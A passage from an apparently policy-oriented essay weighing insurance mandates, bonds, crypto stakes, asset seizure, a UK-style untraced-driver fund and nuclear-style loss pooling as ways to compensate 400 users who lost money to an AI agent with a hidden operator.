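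Shavell finds two reasons not to require full cover in every case. First, some people can't afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it risks. This is less of a problem for a business that can borrow against its future earnings. Second, insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when the likely victims are a firm's own customers, because customers who know about a risk will pay less for the service or avoid it.

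The second result, which seems to count against insurance for customers, assumes that they understand the risk reasonably well. The 400 users were customers, but they didn't know who ran the agent or that $300,000 was the most they could ever recover. The result fits a household much less well than a company that hires an agent after its lawyers have studied the contract.

### Cover bought by the developer or the host

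Authorities could more easily enforce an insurance requirement against the model's developer or the host, since both are known. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and suggest it could apply to developers or to the businesses that deploy their systems. They point out that people who misuse AI may have too little money to pay for the harm. Three of the seven contributors work for an insurer or its research laboratory, so they have an interest in the idea.

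However, liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, so the host's policy pays users nothing if the host isn't liable to them. A legislature would first have to make the host liable, or require a different kind of policy that pays users regardless of who was at fault.

Insurance could cost little per agent. If a host runs 10,000 agents and one of them causes a $2 million loss each year, insurance would cost about $200 per agent a year, plus the insurer's expenses. But careful and careless operators would pay the same unless the host could tell them apart. A host can see whether a customer has proved their identity, and can switch off a server after complaints. The developer in the running example published the model's weights, so it can do neither, and it has no customers to share the premium. An insurance requirement would therefore work better if it applied to the host rather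 than the developer.

### Bonds and stakes

An operator could instead lock up money in advance, as a bond that a court or arbitrator can pay out to victims. The closest equivalent in Shavell's model is a rule that people must own a minimum amount of assets to engage in an activity. Such a rule can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how careful the operator is, because the operator's own money stays at risk.

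A bond can have this effect even if it is smaller than the possible loss. In the example, a bond of $850,000 would make the second check worth buying, although it would cover less than half of the users' losses. The household operator couldn't afford the bond alone but could ask the token holders to contribute, and anyone who contributed would have a good reason to insist on the check. Proportional liability for funders would give them a similar reason.

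A bond is an expensive way to cover rare disasters. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, locking up $2 million costs $100,000 a year regardless of the risk. Insurance for the same amount costs $80,000 if the annual chance of a loss is 4%, but only $2,000 if the chance is 0.1%. Bonds make more sense for small, frequent losses, or as a first layer below an insurance policy.

Xu proposes that agents themselves stake cryptocurrency as collateral, with larger stakes for agents that have poor records. The paper's two other arrangements are a fully liable human sponsor and insurance for every agent. Xu recommends starting mainly with sponsors and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes. One reason is that a liable sponsor would keep tight control of the agent and so limit its independence, although that control is an advantage for an injured user.

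Xu also suggests that an agent without money could stake its reputation, which it would lose if it defaulted. This might deter an agent that depends on repeat business, but a lost reputation would not compensate 400 households.

Somebody also has to decide when to pay out a stake. A smart contract can detect that money left the household agent's wallet, but not that the payment should have gone to a user's landlord. Xu treats proving real-world events to a blockchain as an unsolved problem. A contract that released the money on an arbitrator's signature would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would need a human institution that both sides trusted. The stake should also not be held in the service's own governance tokens, which would lose much of their value once the loss became known.

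### Claims against the agent itself

If nobody arranged a bond, the users could still try to claim against any assets the agent holds. The usual model is ship arrest, the maritime procedure that lets a court seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. The owner can normally recover the ship by providing a guarantee, often from an insurer, and the claim then continues against the guarantee. This gives the owner a strong incentive to come forward.

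Arresting an agent would create much less pressure than arresting a ship, because a ship is a single object worth a great deal to its owner, whereas an operator can start another copy of an agent for almost nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares an agent that copies itself under a new identity to a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. It suggests that courts seize an agent's registered right to do business as well as its money, and that companies that supply AI models check each agent against a list of penalised agents before serving it. The second measure wouldn't stop the household agent, because its operator runs a downloaded copy of the model.

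The same paper proposes a "digital peculium", named after the fund a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner's liability for the slave's dealings was generally limited to the fund's value. A modern version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it started work. This is more useful than arrest because the money is set aside in advance. But if legislators also copied the Roman limit on liability, they would have to set the required amount according to the damage an agent could do. Otherwise, users of an agent with a $300,000 fund could legally recover no more than $300,000, even if they had lost more.

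### The British fund for untraced drivers

Users need another source of compensation when an operator has no insurance, no bond and no known name. Britain has had a similar problem with hit-and-run drivers for decades. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a private non-profit body, began paying victims of uninsured drivers in 1946. According to MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), the bureau later paid some victims of untraced drivers voluntarily, and has done so under an agreement with the government since 1969. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must join MIB and help fund it.

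A victim who can't identify the driver has nobody to sue, so they apply to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB). MIB must investigate the claim rather than defend it as an opponent would, and must show the victim the evidence and give reasons for its decision. Under its *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), MIB pays what a court would have awarded if it finds that the driver would probably have been liable. The victim must cooperate and, if asked, report the accident to the police. MIB can also require the victim to sue anyone else who may be liable, at MIB's expense, and to assign any unpaid judgment to MIB. It treats a driver who gave MIB or the victim a false name as untraced. A fund for AI agents would need the same rule for operators who sign up under invented identities.

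The scheme restricts property claims much more tightly. MIB pays for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle only if someone in the same accident received an award for a significant injury, meaning death, at least two nights in hospital or at least three outpatient sessions. It also deducts £400 from each property claim. If a fund for AI agents copied these rules, the 400 users would get nothing, because the household agent injured nobody.

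Such a rule makes fraud harder, since a driver who hits a wall could otherwise easily blame a stranger who drove off. Fraud would be a serious problem for an AI fund too. Someone could set up an anonymous agent, have it send their own money to a second wallet they control, and claim the loss from the fund. The users' bank statements would show that the money left their accounts, but not who received it. A fund could reduce the risk by paying only when many unconnected people had lost money to the same agent. With a $500 deduction instead of the injury rule, the users would recover $4,500 each on average, or $1.8 million in total.

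MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* records 14,712 new hit-and-run claims and 8,206 new claims against uninsured drivers. MIB paid more than £400 million that year and settled the claims of over 34,000 victims. By the end of the year, it took an average of 271 days to settle a claim. It recovered only £17.8 million from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts, so other motorists bore nearly all of the cost.

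No country appears to run an equivalent fund for AI agents, although the EU's product liability directive allows member states to compensate people who can't recover damages from anyone liable. A fund also needs someone to pay a levy. The Motor Insurers' Bureau can collect from motor insurers because motor insurance is compulsory. Until insurance is compulsory for agents, a levy would have to fall on hosts, model developers or payment companies.

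The four arrangements would work as follows in the running example.

| Arrangement | What the users recover | Effect on the operator's care |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's insurance for $2 million | Everything, if the operator bought it | Good if the insurer can check the safeguards, otherwise possibly harmful |
| Host's insurance for $2 million | Everything, if the law makes the host liable or the policy pays regardless of fault | Depends on what the host can observe |
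| Bond of $850,000 | The bond and whatever is left in the wallet | Good, because the operator's own money is at risk |
| Fund with a $500 deduction per claim | $1.8 million, if the fund covers purely financial losses | None, unless the fund later finds the operator |

### Losses too large for one insurer

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 household agents, each with a 4% chance per year of causing a $2 million loss. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about 40 claims a year, costing $80 million. But if they all use the same model and a single flaw would make them all fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $2 billion in about one year out of 25. The average annual cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Weil and colleagues warn about such shared failures and mention possible losses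 in the hundreds of billions of dollars from an AI system that controls critical infrastructure.

US nuclear operators share losses of this kind under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must buy the most private insurance available, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. These contributions are due only after an accident, so operators don't have to set the money aside in advance. Sharing the losses also gives each company a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants.

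A similar pool could suit the companies that train the most capable models, because there are few of them and most are rich. It would suit operators badly, because a hidden operator would not join, whereas nobody can run a power reactor in secret. The American law also caps the industry's total liability. Congress has promised to consider further help if damages from an accident exceed the cap, but victims have no guarantee of full payment. Weil and colleagues suggest dealing with uninsurable risks through larger punitive damages. A developer whose model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe would pay extra while it still had the money.

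### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

The household operator would have struggled to buy suitable cover even if the law had required it. In late 2025, the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators to approve policy wording that excluded AI-related claims. Berkley's version applied to almost any use of AI by the policyholder. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk, which took effect in January 2026, lets insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

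Those ordinary policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so they would probably not have paid for $2 million sent to the wrong accounts anyway. Professional liability insurance suits that loss better. Berkley's exclusion targeted that type of policy, among others, so it could matter more to users in this position.

Other insurers were introducing cover for AI. Munich Re had insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that covers legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs badly. The policy pays out only if the system performs worse than the insurer expected when assessing it, so a single mistake is not enough. If an agent made one disastrous error in every 100,000 payments when it was assessed, and still does, the policy might not cover those errors.

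The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, combines a safety standard, outside audits and insurance, with a focus on AI agents. If the premium reflects the audit results, this is close to what Shavell's model requires. But such products are for businesses that give their names and let auditors examine their systems, not for hidden operators.

Insurers hesitate partly because they have few past claims from which to estimate losses, and figures for last year's model may be of little use for predicting this year's. They can test agents instead. If an agent makes 30,000 independent test payments without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. That helps insurers price small errors, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk of a rare failure that affects every customer at once, as happened to the 400 users. An insurer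 can still offer a policy with a low limit and a short term, and raise the limit as it learns more. A legislature could likewise start with a modest requirement. Even $500,000 of cover, added to the wallet, would have given the users 40% of their money back.

### Operators who refuse to insure

A hidden operator who ignores a register would ignore an insurance requirement too. In motor insurance, enforcement has reduced this problem but has not ended it. MIB's *Business Plan 2026* reports that claims involving uninsured drivers fell from 25,000 a year in 2004 to around 9,000, though progress has stalled recently. TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026) cites an estimate that people still drive about 300,000 uninsured cars a day, although police seized almost 160,000 in 2025.

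Only a host or a payment company can easily stop an agent the way police can stop a car. MIB plans to test a service that lets local councils check a taxi's insurance before licensing it and alerts them if the policy lapses. A host could use the same kind of service to suspend an agent whose cover had ended. This would especially help when an operator had died or lost interest, since the premiums would eventually stop. It wouldn't catch an operator who moved the agent to a host abroad.

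A fund can compensate the victims of operators who remain uninsured or untraced, but honest operators would pay for it. Motor insurance has drawn the same complaint. A 2017 rule change required the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) to pay for damage to some uninsured drivers' own cars. In MIB's *New Untraced Drivers Agreement and Supplementary Uninsured Drivers Agreement* (2017), one of its senior officers said it "seems crazy" to use honest motorists' premiums this way.

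The burden on each motorist is fairly small. MIB's levy for 2026 is £533.1 million, or about £13 for each of the 42 million policies in its database. The 2025 levy was about 4.5% of the £11.9 billion that motor insurers paid in claims that year, according to their trade association, the ABI. These figures come from a country where most drivers are insured. If half of all agents had no cover, the insured half would pay far more, which would give some of them a reason to drop out.

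A fund could also pass some of its costs on to others who contributed to the harm. MIB wants the right to recover money from manufacturers when a fault in an uninsured self-driving vehicle causes a crash. A fund for AI agents could have a similar right against a model's developer, and could charge hosts a higher levy for customers whose insurance they had not checked. The host in the running example would then have paid more to keep the household agent as a customer, which would have given it a reason to ask who was behind the agent.
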